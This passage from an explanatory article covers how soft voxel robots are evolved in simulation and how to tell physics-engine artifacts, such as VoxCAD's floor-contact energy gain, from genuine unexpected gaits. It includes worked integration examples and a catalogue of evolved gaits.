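# Unexpected strategies of evolved soft-bodied and voxel-based virtual robots

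## How soft robots are evolved in simulation, and what counts as an exploit

A voxel-based soft robot is a grid of small elastic cubes, called voxels, some of which swell and shrink on command while the others bend along with them. This swelling and shrinking, known as volumetric actuation, deforms the whole body and moves it across the floor. Most such robots exist only in simulation. Since about 2010, researchers have designed them mainly with evolutionary algorithms, which breed simulated robots over many generations and usually keep the ones that travel farthest. Some of the selected robots moved in ways nobody had planned, and some of those movements depended on errors in the simulated physics. To tell an error from a discovery, readers need to know something about how the algorithm ranks robots and how the simulator calculates their motion.

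### The evolutionary algorithm

An evolutionary algorithm needs only copying, random variation and selection, as Lehman, Clune and colleagues explain in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a collection of anecdotes from researchers in the field. The program keeps a population of candidate designs, each stored as a string of numbers called its genome. It simulates each candidate for a few seconds and scores it using a formula called the fitness function. The program then discards most of the low scorers, copies the survivors, randomly changes a few numbers in each copy (mutation), and repeats the process. The algorithm has no built-in knowledge of walking, and researchers specify what they want only through the score.

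Kriegman, Cheney and colleagues (2017), in *A Minimal Developmental Model Can Increase Evolvability in Soft Robots*, evolved a population of 30 robots. In each generation, their program made one mutated copy of every robot, added one random newcomer, and cut the 61 back to 30. It favored high fitness and also young lineages, so that newcomers had time to improve before older designs crowded them out. After 2,000 generations, a single run had tried about 60,000 robots. Most of a thousand randomly generated bodies did not move at all, so selection had much to improve.

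One group defined fitness as the distance the robot's center of mass moved forward in eight seconds, divided by the robot's volume. A robot of volume 12 that moved 12 units therefore scored the same as a similarly shaped robot of volume 48 that moved 48. Other groups measure distance alone.

### The body and what drives it

Each cell of the grid is empty, passive or actuated. In the two-dimensional simulator Evolution Gym (Bhatia, Jackson and colleagues, 2022), a cell can be empty, rigid, soft, or a muscle that stretches either sideways or up and down. The simulator turns the grid into a mass-spring lattice, in which the corners of the cells are point masses and springs run along the edges and diagonals. It calculates the forces on every mass and moves each mass a little, repeating this 1,500 times per simulated second. The simulated time between two calculations is the time step.

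The simulator treats the floor as a penalty contact, which means that a corner can sink into the ground and is then pushed out with a force proportional to its depth. Because contact forces take a lot of computation, Evolution Gym calculates this force only at the start of each step and holds it constant until the next. A corner that enters the floor in the middle of a step therefore meets no resistance until the step is over.

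The simplest way to drive the muscles is a sine wave. Kriegman and colleagues changed the edge length of every voxel by

a(t) = 0.2 · sin(2πt / 0.25),

with t in seconds, which gives four cycles per second. An edge of length 1 swings between 0.8 and 1.2, so the volume of the cube swings between about half and 1.7 times its resting value. A robot of this kind senses nothing. It repeats the same cycle whatever happens to it, and if it travels, it does so because of its shape.

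A small neural network can replace the sine wave. In Evolution Gym, the network receives the robot's velocity and the position of every voxel corner relative to the center of mass, and sets each muscle's target length to between 0.6 and 1.6 times its resting length. Reinforcement learning trains a separate network for each new body by trial and error. Evolution acts on the bodies, and a body's fitness is the score it reaches after training.

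### Two ways of writing down a body

A direct encoding has a separate gene for each voxel. A row of five voxels could have the genome *empty, muscle, muscle, soft, empty*. A mutation that turns the fourth entry into *muscle* changes only that voxel. Kriegman and colleagues used a direct encoding for a block of 4 × 4 × 3 voxels, with each voxel's resting edge length as its gene. They made the left and right halves mirror images, so 24 numbers described all 48 voxels. Larger bodies need far longer genomes. A cube of 10 × 10 × 10 voxels needs 5,000 values if each voxel has one value for whether it exists and four for the choice among four materials.

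The alternative is a compositional pattern-producing network, or CPPN, which Stanley proposed in *Exploiting Regularity Without Development* as a way to avoid simulating embryonic growth. A CPPN is a formula that takes a voxel's coordinates and returns its material. The program applies the same formula at every position in the grid.

If the formula is the bell-shaped curve e^(−x²), its values at positions −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 are about 0.02, 0.37, 1, 0.37 and 0.02. A rule that places a voxel wherever the value exceeds 0.1 fills the three middle positions and leaves the two ends empty. The body is symmetric although no gene specifies symmetry. A mutation that widens the curve to e^(−x²/4) raises the end values to 0.37, so both ends fill at once. A sine produces repetition. If muscle goes wherever sin(πx/2) is positive, a row that starts at position 0 has muscle at positions 1, 5, 9 and so on.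 Feeding one function into another combines their effects. In Stanley's example, a bell curve followed by a sine yields two mirrored sets of segments. Evolution usually starts with very small networks of such functions and adds to them over the generations.

*Unshackling Evolution* (Cheney, MacCurdy and colleagues, 2013) compared the two encodings on cubes of up to 1,000 voxels, with 35 runs of 1,000 generations for each. The CPPN's inputs were each voxel's x, y and z coordinates and its distance from the center. The CPPN robots traveled much farther, while the directly encoded ones barely improved on their random ancestors. This is probably because the CPPN robots' muscles were better coordinated. A CPPN produces large patches of one material, and all the muscle in a patch swells at the same time. In the directly encoded bodies, the materials were scattered, and neighboring voxels often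 worked against each other.

That ranking did not carry over to Evolution Gym, where Bhatia and colleagues found that a plain genetic algorithm outperformed the CPPN method overall. The genetic algorithm used a direct encoding in which each voxel had a 10% chance of changing. The CPPN method did well on locomotion but fell behind on tasks such as lifting a box. The robots had fewer than 100 voxels, and each had a trained network that could coordinate the muscles of an irregular body. The 2013 result is therefore best read as applying to large grids whose muscles follow a fixed rhythm.

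### Why researchers turned to soft bodies

Beyond the choice of encoding, Cheney and colleagues asked why evolved virtual creatures were, in their judgment, not obviously more complex or more natural than the block creatures that the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims had evolved nearly two decades earlier, in 1994. One explanation they considered was that almost everyone had built creatures from rigid blocks and cylinders. Animals combine bone, muscle and soft tissue in arbitrary shapes, and an octopus arm or an elephant's trunk moves in ways that a chain of hinged blocks cannot. Soft materials might therefore allow more complex and natural creatures to evolve.

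The experiments partly support this hypothesis. With a single muscle material, evolution produced only simple jumping and bouncing, and progress stopped early. Adding a soft passive material increased the distance traveled, and so did then adding a second muscle that contracts while the first expands. A stiff, bone-like material made no significant difference. Cheney and colleagues also challenged several scientists to design a fast robot by hand from the same materials. None of their designs beat the evolved robots, though the group was too small to count as data.

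But the 2013 experiments included no rigid robots. The field had no agreed measure of complexity or naturalness, and Cheney and colleagues said they could not compare their robots directly with rigid ones. Soft materials alone were also not enough for good performance, since the directly encoded robots used the same materials and performed poorly. The hypothesis motivated the work, but the experiments did not settle it.

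Soft bodies also take more computation to simulate than rigid ones, because every corner of every voxel moves separately, while a rigid block moves as one piece. Researchers who need tens of thousands of evaluations therefore have good reason to choose a lightweight simulator and a coarse time step, which lead to larger numerical errors.

### Four outcomes and the tests for them

When an evolved robot does something odd, any of four things may have happened.

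| Outcome | What happens | How to identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a simulation artifact | The robot gains its score from an error in the calculation, which the modeled material would not show | Rerun the same robot with a smaller time step |
| Gap in the fitness function | The motion is physically possible and scores well, but it is not what the researchers wanted | Check what the formula measured |
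| Unexpected but sound gait | The robot does what the researchers wanted, in a way they had not foreseen | Apply both checks, then build the robot |
| Failure to transfer | The built robot behaves differently from the simulated one | Build the robot |

A strategy is an exploit only if it relies on an artifact or a fitness gap. Lehman and colleagues describe close equivalents of everything in the table except failure to transfer, which arises only when someone builds the robot.

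Rerunning a suspicious robot with a smaller time step can show whether its speed comes from integration error. Erez, Tassa and Todorov point out in *Simulation Tools for Model-Based Robotics* that the methods simulators use to advance time become exact as the step h shrinks to zero. The accumulated error is proportional to hⁿ for a method of order n, so halving the step halves the error with the simplest methods, where n is 1. Erez and colleagues ran each physics engine with a step of 1/64 of a millisecond as a reference and measured how far coarser runs strayed from it. The suspicious robot's speed should fall away as the step shrinks if it comes from this error, and otherwise settle at a fixed value.

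Two runs of a bouncing robot can drift apart even when neither is wrong, because the motion is almost chaotic, so Erez and colleagues compared only short stretches of motion. For a gait, average speed over several runs is a better guide than the exact path. A smaller time step solves the model's equations more accurately, but it does not correct errors in the model itself, such as a wrong friction law or springs that stretch in a way that silicone does not.

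Some software faults do not depend on the time step. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, audited simulated tests of rigid robot arms in which objects shot out of the containers where the robot had just placed them. They traced this to a fixed threshold in the collision code of PhysX, a common physics engine, which made the engine report an overlap of about two centimeters between an object and a thin wall that were not touching. The threshold concerns the size of small triangles, so a shorter time step would not have removed the false contact, but lowering the threshold did.

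Zhou and colleagues use a more general form of the rerun. They replay the recorded commands exactly, change one numerical setting, and check whether the outcome changes. Finding an artifact in a recording is not enough, since they also found artifacts in episodes that succeeded. A robot driven by a sine wave repeats its commands anyway, but a neural network controller has to be replayed from the recording, because it would otherwise respond to the altered motion with new commands, and both the setting and the commands would have changed.

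Without running a new simulation, researchers can look for exploits by comparing a robot's behavior with what the fitness function was meant to reward. If the score is the displacement of the center of mass from its starting point, a tall body can gain distance by toppling over, as some of the 1994 block creatures did. Kriegman and colleagues ruled out rolling in advance by giving a score of zero to any robot that rolled onto its top, because rolling balls would otherwise have crowded out more interesting gaits. Rolling breaks no law of physics, so whether it counts as an exploit depends on what the researchers intended, and if they never wrote that down, they can change their criteria afterwards. The comparison also doesn't establish whether a motion was physically possible.

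Some gaps between what an experiment is meant to select for and what it actually selects for come from the procedure, and can't be seen in the fitness formula or in a video. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping the Evolutionary Dynamics of Robot Morphology via Adaptive Control Learning*, trained controllers for robots that carry a box in Evolution Gym. After 1,000 rounds of training, a common cutoff, one body was ahead of another, but by round 3,000 the second was substantially better. Among the high-performing bodies, learning speed and final performance were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.05. An experiment that stops early therefore selects for quick learners, even though its formula measures only how well the robot carries the box.

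An unexpected gait is one the researchers didn't predict, so nothing in the simulator distinguishes it from other gaits. A gait that passes the rerun and the fitness check has no known fault, but the model may still contain errors. A physical copy that moves the same way is much stronger evidence that the gait doesn't depend on them. Such evidence is scarce. Song and colleagues kept to simulation because of what they call the prohibitive cost of fabrication.

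Howison, Hauser and colleagues (2020) report in *Reality-assisted evolution of soft robots through large-scale physical experimentation* that evolved designs often do not perform as expected once built, and that some cannot be built with available manufacturing methods. The difference between simulated and real behavior is called the reality gap. When a built robot fails, the failure alone is not enough to identify the cause. The design may have depended on a simulation artifact, or the silicone may have been too stiff, the air supply too slow or the floor too slippery. A success is also limited evidence, because it tests one copy on one surface, and that copy may move for a different reason than the simulated robot did.

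Building robots is slow, so some groups screen designs first. One method that Howison and colleagues review is to randomly disturb the simulated body, controller or surroundings and keep only the designs that still work. Another is to build a few robots, measure how far each departs from its simulation, and use those measurements to steer the search toward designs likely to work when built. Random disturbance removes gaits that need perfect conditions, but it can miss a gait that relies on an error present in every run, such as a badly modeled floor.

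## The VoxCAD simulator and the robots that vibrated across its floor

One of the best-known exploits in soft-robot evolution came from a badly modeled floor in VoxCAD, the program in which Cheney and colleagues evolved their robots in 2013. Creative Machines Lab's *VoxCad* describes the software as a physics library called Voxelyze with a graphical program around it for building and watching objects made of voxels. The code is open source, and many later studies of soft robots use it.

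Hiller and Lipson (2012) explain how the engine works in *Dynamic Simulation of Soft Heterogeneous Objects*. They wanted a simulator for automated design, which needs a great many physical evaluations, so they tried to balance accuracy against computing time. The exploit depended on several of their compromises.

### Masses joined by beams

The VoxCAD engine places one mass at the center of each voxel, whereas the two-dimensional Evolution Gym places point masses at the corners of square cells. Each VoxCAD mass can move in three directions and rotate about three axes, and a beam connects it to each neighboring voxel. The beams resist stretching, sideways shearing, bending and twisting, so a coarse grid behaves much like a solid block of rubber.

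The beam has the same cross-section as the voxel, so its resistance to stretching follows from the material. For a voxel of edge length l and a material of elastic modulus E (its resistance to being stretched), the stiffness is

k = E·l² / l = E·l.

A 1 cm voxel with a modulus of 100,000 pascals, at the soft end of the range for silicone, has a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per meter. A pull of one newton, about the weight of a small apple, stretches it by a millimeter.

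When two neighboring voxels have different moduli E₁ and E₂, the engine gives the beam between them the modulus 2E₁E₂/(E₁ + E₂), as if two half-length springs were joined end to end. The softer half does most of the stretching. If one voxel is 100 times stiffer than the other, the beam is only about twice as stiff as a beam between two soft voxels.

Muscles work by changing the beam's resting length. Hiller and Lipson treat this as thermal expansion, with a "temperature" that rises and falls. In one demonstration, a material expands by 2% per degree and its temperature swings 30 degrees either way, so its resting length grows and shrinks by 60%.

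The beam formulas assume small angles between neighboring voxels. A long body can curl up without breaking this assumption, because each joint bends only a little. Accuracy drops where two adjacent voxels bend sharply against each other.

### How the engine advances time

At each time step the engine calculates every force from the current positions and then moves all the voxels together. For a voxel of mass m, with momentum p, position x and total force F, the update has two stages:

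p_new = p_old + F·dt

x_new = x_old + (p_new / m)·dt

Rotation follows the same pattern. The second line uses the new momentum to update the position. The plain Euler method would use the old momentum, and the energy of a mass oscillating on a spring would then grow by a factor of 1 + (ω·dt)² at every step, where ω = √(k/m) is the natural frequency in radians per second. With the two-stage version, usually called semi-implicit Euler, the energy fluctuates slightly but does not build up, as long as ω·dt stays below 2. When Drewello (2013), in *Specifics on Source Code for Voxelyze*, asked on the software's mailing list how the solver worked, a reply signed "Jon" called the method "(smart) Euler integration".

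Hiller and Lipson considered a more accurate method, fourth-order Runge-Kutta, which calculates the forces at several trial positions within each step. They rejected it because it is poorly suited to very large numbers of voxels and to friction that abruptly sticks and slips.

They also give a rule for the time step:

dt < 1/(2πω), with ω = √(k/m).

The engine calculates ω for every bond from the bond's stiffness and the lighter of the two masses it joins, and the highest value in the body limits the time step, dt. The rule is cautious because it keeps ω·dt at or below 0.16. A full oscillation takes 2π/ω seconds, so the fastest bond gets about 40 steps per oscillation.

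In a body made of one material with density ρ, each voxel has mass ρ·l³, and the longest permitted step is (l/2π)·√(ρ/E). Small, light, stiff voxels therefore need short steps. A 1 cm voxel with the modulus above and the density of water has ω = 1,000 radians per second, which limits the step to 0.16 milliseconds.

Simulating ten seconds of movement then takes about 63,000 steps. On one thread of a desktop processor, Hiller and Lipson's engine made roughly 500,000 voxel updates per second. At that rate, simulating a robot of 1,000 voxels for ten seconds takes about two minutes, and a population of 30 takes about an hour per generation. Doubling the time step would halve both times.

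### Damping and the floor

Without damping, numerical errors would leave the voxels jittering. The engine therefore applies a force to each bonded voxel that opposes its motion relative to its neighbor:

F = 2ζ·√(mk)·v.

Here v is the relative velocity after subtracting the motion and rotation that the two voxels share, so this damping doesn't slow a robot that flies or tumbles as a whole. The damping ratio ζ is normally 1, which is critical damping: a displaced mass returns to rest as fast as it can without overshooting. Critical damping reduced the leftover jitter in Hiller and Lipson's test by about seven orders of magnitude. The body as a whole still wobbles for a long time, so the engine can also damp each voxel's motion relative to the ground by an adjustable amount.

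Users set a separate damping ratio for collisions, anywhere from 0 to 1, so a simulation can critically damp every bond and still have a springy floor.

The floor is a penalty contact, in which a spring pushes out any voxel that sinks in. An infinitely stiff spring would be closer to a real tabletop but would require an infinitely short time step. Hiller and Lipson therefore gave the floor the same stiffness as whichever voxel is touching it, so that floor contact never forces the engine to shorten its time step. They acknowledged that this allows "significant floor penetration in some cases" but judged the resulting behavior qualitatively appropriate.

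The *Basic* demonstration in the documentation for gpuVoxels, a later version for graphics processors, can be used to estimate how far a voxel sinks into the floor. A single 1 cm voxel, with the same modulus and density as in the example above, falls from a height of one voxel and bounces without damping. It lands at about 0.44 meters per second. On a floor as stiff as the voxel, it should sink about 0.44 mm, or 4% of its height. At rest it would sink only a hundredth of a millimeter. The soft floor therefore causes a modest error for ordinary gaits with short steps.

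Sideways forces follow the Coulomb friction model, whose limits matter more for physical robots. A resting voxel stays put until the horizontal force exceeds a set multiple of the force pressing it into the floor. Once it slides, friction slows it with a force proportional to that pressing force. There is no friction on a voxel that has lifted off the floor. The engine also stops a sliding voxel if friction would reverse its direction within one time step. The cutoff speed is proportional to the length of the time step, dt, so a longer step stops sliding voxels earlier.

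### What Hiller and Lipson validated

Hiller and Lipson tested the simulator on cantilevers, which are beams fixed at one end. A thin beam of 20 voxels, each 1 mm across, carried a tiny load at its free end. The simulated tip moved 0.822 mm, compared with 0.823 mm from the textbook formula. A thicker beam of 10 × 5 × 5 voxels bent by 0.538 mm, compared with 0.546 mm from a standard linear finite-element calculation. They suspected that the linear method was less accurate than their simulation here, because it ignores how the beam's shape changes as it bends.

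To test motion, they struck the free end of the thin beam, with damping almost off, and measured the frequencies at which it vibrated. Their table lists 404 Hz for the simulation and 389 Hz for theory in the slowest mode, a gap of about 4% that widens to 10% in the sixth. They write, however, that the simulated frequencies were slightly lower than the theoretical ones, so the table's two column headings are probably swapped. In beam theory, the sixth frequency of a cantilever is 84.9 times the first. The numbers under the simulation heading have this ratio, while those under the theory heading have a ratio of 80.2.

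These are good results for a fast simulator, and they support its treatment of bending and vibration in soft bodies. But the beams never touched the floor, and Hiller and Lipson did not test contact forces, rebound heights or sliding distances against theory or measurement. They also warned against drawing scientific conclusions from collisions between two soft bodies. A walking robot depends on contact with the ground at every stride, so the untested contact model matters as much for locomotion as the model of bending and vibration.

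### Robots of a few cells

Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which Cheney and colleagues evolved robots for locomotion in this simulator. The program's time steps were set by a rule of thumb that bodies with more cells were less stable, so the more cells a body had, the shorter its time steps were.

Over the generations the robots shrank to a few cells, which lengthened their time steps. A cell at the bottom could then be above the floor at one step and well inside it at the next, with no contact force in between. The engine responded by pushing the cell upward with a force proportional to its depth in the floor. This push could give the robot more energy than it had lost in landing, and the robots vibrated and drifted quickly across the ground.

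Simulated objects ordinarily sink into the ground a little before being pushed out. In a teaching note from the University of Illinois, for example, a single Euler step carries a ball into the ground, and a correction then moves it out. The trouble in VoxCAD came from the size of the overlap relative to the floor's stiffness, and from a selection process that rewarded speed however the robots gained it. Karl Sims's twitching swimmers of 1994 had similarly gained speed from Euler integration errors.

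Lehman and colleagues do not explain how an upward push turned into sideways travel, but the friction model is a likely explanation. A vibrating cell briefly presses hard on the floor, which makes friction strong, and then lifts off, which removes it. If the body leans or swings one way while the cell grips the floor and the other way while it is in the air, the robot moves a little in each cycle. In one of Hiller and Lipson's demonstrations, a four-legged robot walked forward by combining floor friction with the side-to-side swing of its head. The vibrating robots may have worked similarly, with the floor supplying much of the energy.

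The anecdote includes no body sizes, time steps or speeds, but its explanation fits the engine's published equations. A simple calculation shows how much energy such a contact could add.

### An illustration: one bouncing mass

As an illustration, though not a reconstruction of any evolved robot, suppose a single mass hits a springy floor at speed V and leaves at speed W, with no damping or gravity. The engine moves the mass using its two-stage update, and the floor pushes it upward with a force of k times its depth whenever it is below the surface. In exact physics, the spring would return all the energy it absorbed, so W would equal V.

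Suppose ω·dt = 1.2, about seven and a half times the published limit. The table shows two landings that differ only in where the mass is when a step begins. Distances are in units of V·dt, the distance the mass falls in one step, and speeds are in units of V.

| | Starts exactly at the surface | Starts half a step's fall below it |
|---|---|---|
| Start | height 0, velocity −1 | height −0.50, velocity −1 |
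| After one step | height −1.00, velocity −1.00 | height −0.78, velocity −0.28 |
| After two steps | height −0.56, velocity +0.44 | height +0.06, velocity +0.84 |
| After three steps | height +0.69, velocity +1.25 | already in the air |
| Energy on leaving | 55% more than on arrival | 29% less than on arrival |

The mass that starts at the surface has not yet entered the floor, so the floor applies no force and the mass sinks into it for a full step. The floor then pushes back with a force based on this excessive depth. The mass gains extra speed again on the way out because it crosses the surface a little before halfway through the last step, but the engine applies the force it calculated at the start for the whole step. The mass in the right-hand column meets resistance earlier and leaves with less speed.

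The largest possible gain follows from a quantity that the update keeps exactly constant while the mass is in contact with the spring. With height x (negative below the surface) and velocity v, it is

Q = v² + ω²x² − ω²·dt·x·v.

On arrival, the first position below the surface lies at some depth d between 0 and V·dt. Substituting it gives Q = V² − ω²·d·(V·dt − d), which is at most V². On departure, the first position above the surface lies at some height e between 0 and W·dt, and Q = W² − ω²·e·(W·dt − e). The subtracted term is largest when e is half of W·dt, so Q is at least W²·(1 − (ω·dt)²/4). Because Q has the same value at both ends,

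W² ≤ V² / (1 − (ω·dt)²/4).

The same reasoning in reverse gives the largest possible loss: W² is never below V²·(1 − (ω·dt)²/4). Within these bounds, whether the mass gains or loses depends on when it lands.

At the published limit, where ω·dt is 0.16, the energy gain is at most about 0.6% per contact, which even light damping would more than cancel. At 1.2 the maximum is 56%, and the landing in the left-hand column nearly reaches it. Five landings in a row with that timing would multiply the energy by nine.

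A robot with random timing would have some gains and some losses. At ω·dt = 1.2, the average over evenly spread starting depths is a gain of about 7%. Evolution can do better than this average. The simulation is deterministic, so a body whose rhythm brings its feet down at a favorable moment does so in every evaluation, and selection for distance favors such bodies.

The value 1.2 is extreme. In a robot of two voxels with critically damped bonds, the bonds would become unstable once ω·dt exceeded about 0.73, and the robot would visibly fly apart. At 0.7 the robot would hold together, but an undamped floor contact could still add up to 14% per landing. Between 0.16 and 0.7, then, a small body looks stable while its contacts with the floor create noticeable amounts of energy.

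### The three patches

According to Lehman and colleagues, Cheney and colleagues increased the damping of voxels in contact with the ground, raised the minimum size of a robot, and adjusted the time-step calculation to reduce ground penetration.

Contact damping removes the energy after the error has created it. In the bouncing-mass example, still at ω·dt = 1.2, a contact damping ratio of 0.2 turns the 55% gain into a loss of about 65%, and no other starting depth gives a smaller loss. But real rubber bounces too, so strong damping at the floor also takes energy from robots that hop or gallop legitimately.

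Extra damping, however, helps only if the time step is reasonably short. The engine calculates the damping force from the velocity at the start of a step and applies it for the whole step. If the step is too long, the force stops the mass and then pushes it back the other way. With ω·dt = 1.2 and critical damping, the mass that started at the surface would leave with eight times its original energy.

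The minimum size stopped robots from getting long time steps by being small. It did not change the contact calculation, so the same error would return if anything else lengthened the step. It also excluded every small robot, including any that moved without relying on the error.

Only the adjusted time step dealt with the cause. A shorter step reduces how far a cell can fall unopposed and how long an outdated force keeps pushing. Lehman and colleagues do not give the new formula, but it could work like the one in Itasca's particle simulator PFC. According to Itasca's *Timestep Determination*, PFC calculates one limit from stiffness and another from how far pieces move, then uses the smaller. VoxCAD's published rule contains only the stiffness limit, so a fast robot gets the same time step as a slow one made of the same material.

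Cheney and colleagues applied several remedies, so the anecdote cannot show how much each contributed. The cleanest check would have been to rerun one of the vibrating robots with a smaller time step and no other changes. If the explanation is right, the robot should have stopped drifting, but the account doesn't mention such a test.

A simple stability check would not have caught these robots. Abdel-Rahman (2020), who adapted the Voxelyze code at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, included a test that halts the simulation when any beam's strain exceeds 100, meaning it has stretched by more than a hundred times its length. This test detects exploding bodies, but it would miss a robot that stays in one piece while gaining a few percent of energy at each landing.

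Later users of Voxelyze also had to work around instability, often by changing the modeled robot. *How morphological development can guide evolution* (Kriegman, Cheney and Bongard, 2017) let a voxel's resting length evolve to as little as 0.25 cm. Small voxels made the simulation unstable, so the program scaled down their muscle strokes, from full strength at 1 cm to none at 0.25 cm. If larger voxels evolved in such an experiment, it might be partly because of this rule, since only larger voxels could move at full strength.

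The simulations for *A soft robot that adapts to environments through shape change* (2020) began with a modulus of 100 kPa and a density of 1,000 kg/m³. To make the simulation faster and more stable, the researchers raised both in stages, to 400 kPa and 3,000 kg/m³. Real silicone has about the original density, so the simulated robot ended up three times too heavy for its size. By the 2012 rule, tripling the density lengthens the permitted step by a factor of 1.7, but quadrupling the stiffness halves it, for a net reduction of 13%. A longer permitted step therefore can't explain the improvement, which may have come from smaller deformations in the stiffer body.

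Extra weight also changes which robots succeed. In *Interoceptive robustness through environment-mediated morphological development*, Kriegman, Cheney and colleagues (2018) used heavier materials than earlier Voxelyze studies. Many body shapes that could previously move collapsed under their own weight unless they were made of stiffer material. Kriegman and colleagues present this as a realistic trade-off, since the stiffest voxels in their model could support a body but not actuate. The winners of studies with different material densities are therefore not directly comparable, even when the studies use the same engine.

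### Cell count or bond frequency

The anecdote still doesn't fit the engine's published description on one point: in the anecdote, the time step depends on the number of cells, but under the 2012 rule it depends only on the stiffness and mass of the fastest bond. Under that rule, a robot of four soft voxels gets the same time step as one of 400 voxels of the same kind.

The experiments may have used their own rule for the time step, since a research group could have replaced or adjusted the engine's limit without changing the engine. In Abdel-Rahman's version, the caller supplies the time step, and the code calculates a recommended value only if the caller passes a negative number. The settings listed in gpuVoxels include "DtFrac", apparently a fraction by which to scale the step.

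A rule based on cell count would have some physical basis, because small bodies remain stable at longer time steps. In a row of identical voxels, neighbors move in opposite directions in the fastest vibration, which gets faster as the row gets longer because inner voxels have a spring on each side. With critically damped bonds, the longest stable step falls from about 0.73/ω for two voxels to 0.53/ω for three and 0.41/ω for a very long row. But most of the difference appears within the first few cells, and the limit of 0.16/ω is safe for all of these rows. A rule that kept lengthening the step as bodies shrank could easily have exceeded the stable limit for floor contact, even if the bonds remained stable.

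It is also possible that cell count mattered only indirectly. Cheney and colleagues included a stiff, bone-like material alongside the soft ones. If that material were 100 times stiffer, two adjacent bone voxels would cut the permitted time step to a tenth. A single bone voxel surrounded by soft ones would cut it by less than a third, because the soft half of each beam does most of the stretching. A body of a few cells is less likely to contain two adjacent bone voxels, so small robots would tend to get longer steps under the 2012 rule too. For a body of one material, that rule keeps ω·dt at the floor to 0.16 or less. The gain in the illustration is then at most 0.6% per contact, which seems too little to drive a robot quickly across the ground.

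If a soft body has a single bone voxel on its underside, the floor beneath that voxel takes on the full stiffness of the bone, while the bonds that limit the time step are only about twice as stiff as soft ones. At the contact, ω·dt could then reach about 1.1, and an undamped landing could gain up to 47%. The published rule alone might therefore have permitted the exploit in some mixed bodies. A separate rule in the experiments would match the anecdote more directly, because in the anecdote the time step depends on the cell count itself, but the published accounts do not establish whether there was one.

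## Unexpected gaits with no known simulator fault

Most of the odd gaits that evolved in VoxCAD have no known connection to errors in its physics. Cheney and colleagues collected many of them in their 2013 experiment on grids of 10 × 10 × 10 voxels. Each population had 30 robots, and fitness was the distance the center of mass had moved after 10 cycles of muscle activity.

Two of the four materials were muscles that swelled and shrank by 20% in opposition to each other. Both followed the same clock, so only the shape of the body and the layout of its materials could turn this pulsing into travel. Robots encoded by a CPPN improved quickly in the early generations, while different gaits were still competing, and more slowly once a single gait dominated each run.

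### Six ways of moving

Cheney and colleagues sorted the evolved robots into six common classes by eye, but they wrote down definitions first and archived the robots so that others could check the sorting.

| Gait | Typical body | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| L-Walker | Blocky, bent into an L | Pivots at the bend as if on a hinge |
| Incher | Sharp spine, with the two muscles divided along a diagonal | Arches its back to pull the rear leg up to the front legs, then flattens and reaches forward |
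| Push-Pull | Large hind leg, often a head on a thin neck | Pushes off with the hind leg, then twists or tips its head or front limb to pull itself along |
| Jitter | Long, often mainly one muscle material | Bounces its rear section up and down, which pushes the body forward |
| Jumper | Upright, often mainly one muscle material | Springs into the air and uses its weight to angle the jump and the fall |
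| Wings | Two arms that swing about a vertical axis | Brings the arms to the front, then pushes them down and out to the sides |

Rarer robots trotted on opposite legs or pulled themselves along with a kind of trunk. One galloped on long legs stiffened with the bone-like material. In a preliminary test with obstacles, a robot evolved "teeth" that hooked onto rings on the ground.

Much of this variety depends on bending. If one layer of muscle swells while the one beneath it shrinks, the body curls like the two-metal strip in an old thermostat. If the 20% refers to volume, a voxel's edges lengthen by about 6% and shorten by about 7%. By the standard formula for such strips, a strip two voxels thick and ten long would bend through about 58 degrees, while a solid block ten voxels thick would bend through only about 12. A body made of a single muscle material swells all at once and can do little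 except bounce. In the 2013 runs, adding soft passive tissue produced L-Walkers, and most of the other gaits needed the second muscle.

### What the penalties changed

Cheney and colleagues also ran the experiment with three penalties, each in a separate treatment. One was for the number of voxels, like the effort of carrying weight, and another for the number of muscle voxels, like the energy cost of contracting them. The last was for the number of faces where voxels touch, by analogy with animals in warm places that overheat if they have too little surface. The program multiplied the distance traveled by

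1 − (penalty measure / its maximum).

Under the voxel penalty, a 400-voxel robot was scored at 60% of the distance it traveled and an 800-voxel robot at 20%, so the larger robot had to travel three times as far to get the same score.

Final performance was similar with and without penalties, except that robots penalized for muscle did significantly worse than unpenalized robots (p = 1.9 × 10⁻⁵). The paper calls this a comparison of final fitness values, but its graph shows distance, so it is unclear whether the compared values included the penalty.

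The bodies and gaits changed much more. Robots used more voxels when there was no voxel penalty, and more passive tissue when only muscle was penalized. L-Walkers were more common without a voxel penalty. Jitter, Jumper and Wings robots did not evolve in any of the runs with four materials and no penalty. Very different gaits must therefore achieve similar distances in this simulator, so a modest change in the scoring can determine which one evolves.

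### Bouncing by muscle or by floor

Of the six gaits, the Jitter looks most like the earlier exploit, in which the simulator pushed sunken cells out of the floor with too much force. Cheney and colleagues describe the Jitter as a gait in which muscle lifts and drops a large rear section, so the bouncing should keep time with the muscles and die out if they stop. In the exploit, the floor supplied much of the energy, so a robot might have kept bouncing without its muscles. A robot could also use both sources, since the floor might add a little energy each time the robot lands from a muscle-driven bounce.

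The Jitter is probably an ordinary bounce. A body of one muscle material has few other ways to move, and single-muscle runs produced bouncing without any penalty. For a body of one material, the engine's published time-step rule limits the energy gain to about 0.6% per landing, or less than 7% over ten landings (one per muscle cycle), even without damping. If jittering had provided a lot of free energy, it should have appeared in the no-cost runs, where only distance counted.

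A simulator fault has not been ruled out, however. With all four materials available, the Jitter evolved only in runs with a penalty. Two of the penalties favored bodies with fewer voxels or fewer connections, and in the exploit the smallest bodies had the longest time steps. The 2013 paper does not state its time step or floor damping, or whether its runs used the patched program.

Researchers might settle the question by rerunning each Jitter robot with a half and a quarter of the original time step, and once more with the muscles switched off partway through. The public archive, *Data from* (2014), contains the settings, the final generation of robots and data on the champions. Neither the 2013 paper nor the later studies discussed below report such a test.

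In *Investigating Premature Convergence in Co-optimization of Morphology and Control* (2024), robots in Evolution Gym receive new muscle commands only every fifth time step, because faster changes might make the simulation unstable. This prevents the fastest commanded vibrations, but not vibrations that start from contact with the floor.

### Squeezing through a hole

A task that a rigid body of the same size could not do shows what softness adds better than crossing flat ground, which rigid robots can also do. Cheney, Bongard and Lipson (2015) chose such a task in *Evolving Soft Robots in Tight Spaces*. They put robots of up to 11 × 11 × 11 voxels inside a rigid cage with a round hole, 10 voxels across, in each side. Each hole had about 65% of the area of the robot's largest possible face.

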